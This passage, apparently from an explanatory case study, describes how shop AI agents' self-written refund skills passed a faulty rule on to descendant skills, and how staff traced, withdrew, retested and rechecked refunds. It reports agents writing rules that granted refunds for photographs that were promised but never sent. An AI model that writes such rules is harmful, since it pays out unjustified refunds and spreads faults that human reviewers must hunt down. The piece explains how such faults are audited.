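| Wrong colour | Its author had read the missing-parts skill | The same rule in different words | Withdrawn | 30 |
| Photo checklist | Its author had read the damaged-goods skill | Only a list of useful camera angles | Approved again | 0 |

Searching for the faulty sentence or checking only the first generation would have missed the wrong-colour skill. Deleting every descendant unread would have lost the photo checklist, which is harmless and useful.

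Staff now have 240 + 60 + 30 = 330 refunds to recheck. They start with the 45 that have no photograph on file and find that 15, worth $600, were unjustified. They then check a sample of the other 285 in case the skill had a second fault. The late-parcels skill isn't a descendant of the damaged-goods skill, but its approval requires a new test whenever that skill changes, so it returns to testing once the corrected damaged-goods skill is ready.

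The fault may also come back. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well existing methods repair the descendants of a bad update, or on what happens once an agent starts learning again. The shop's agents may still have records of customers who were pleased to get a refund after only promising a photograph, and could write the same rule again. Staff should therefore test every new refund skill on a case where the customer promised a photograph but didn't send it, and search the library again after a few weeks.
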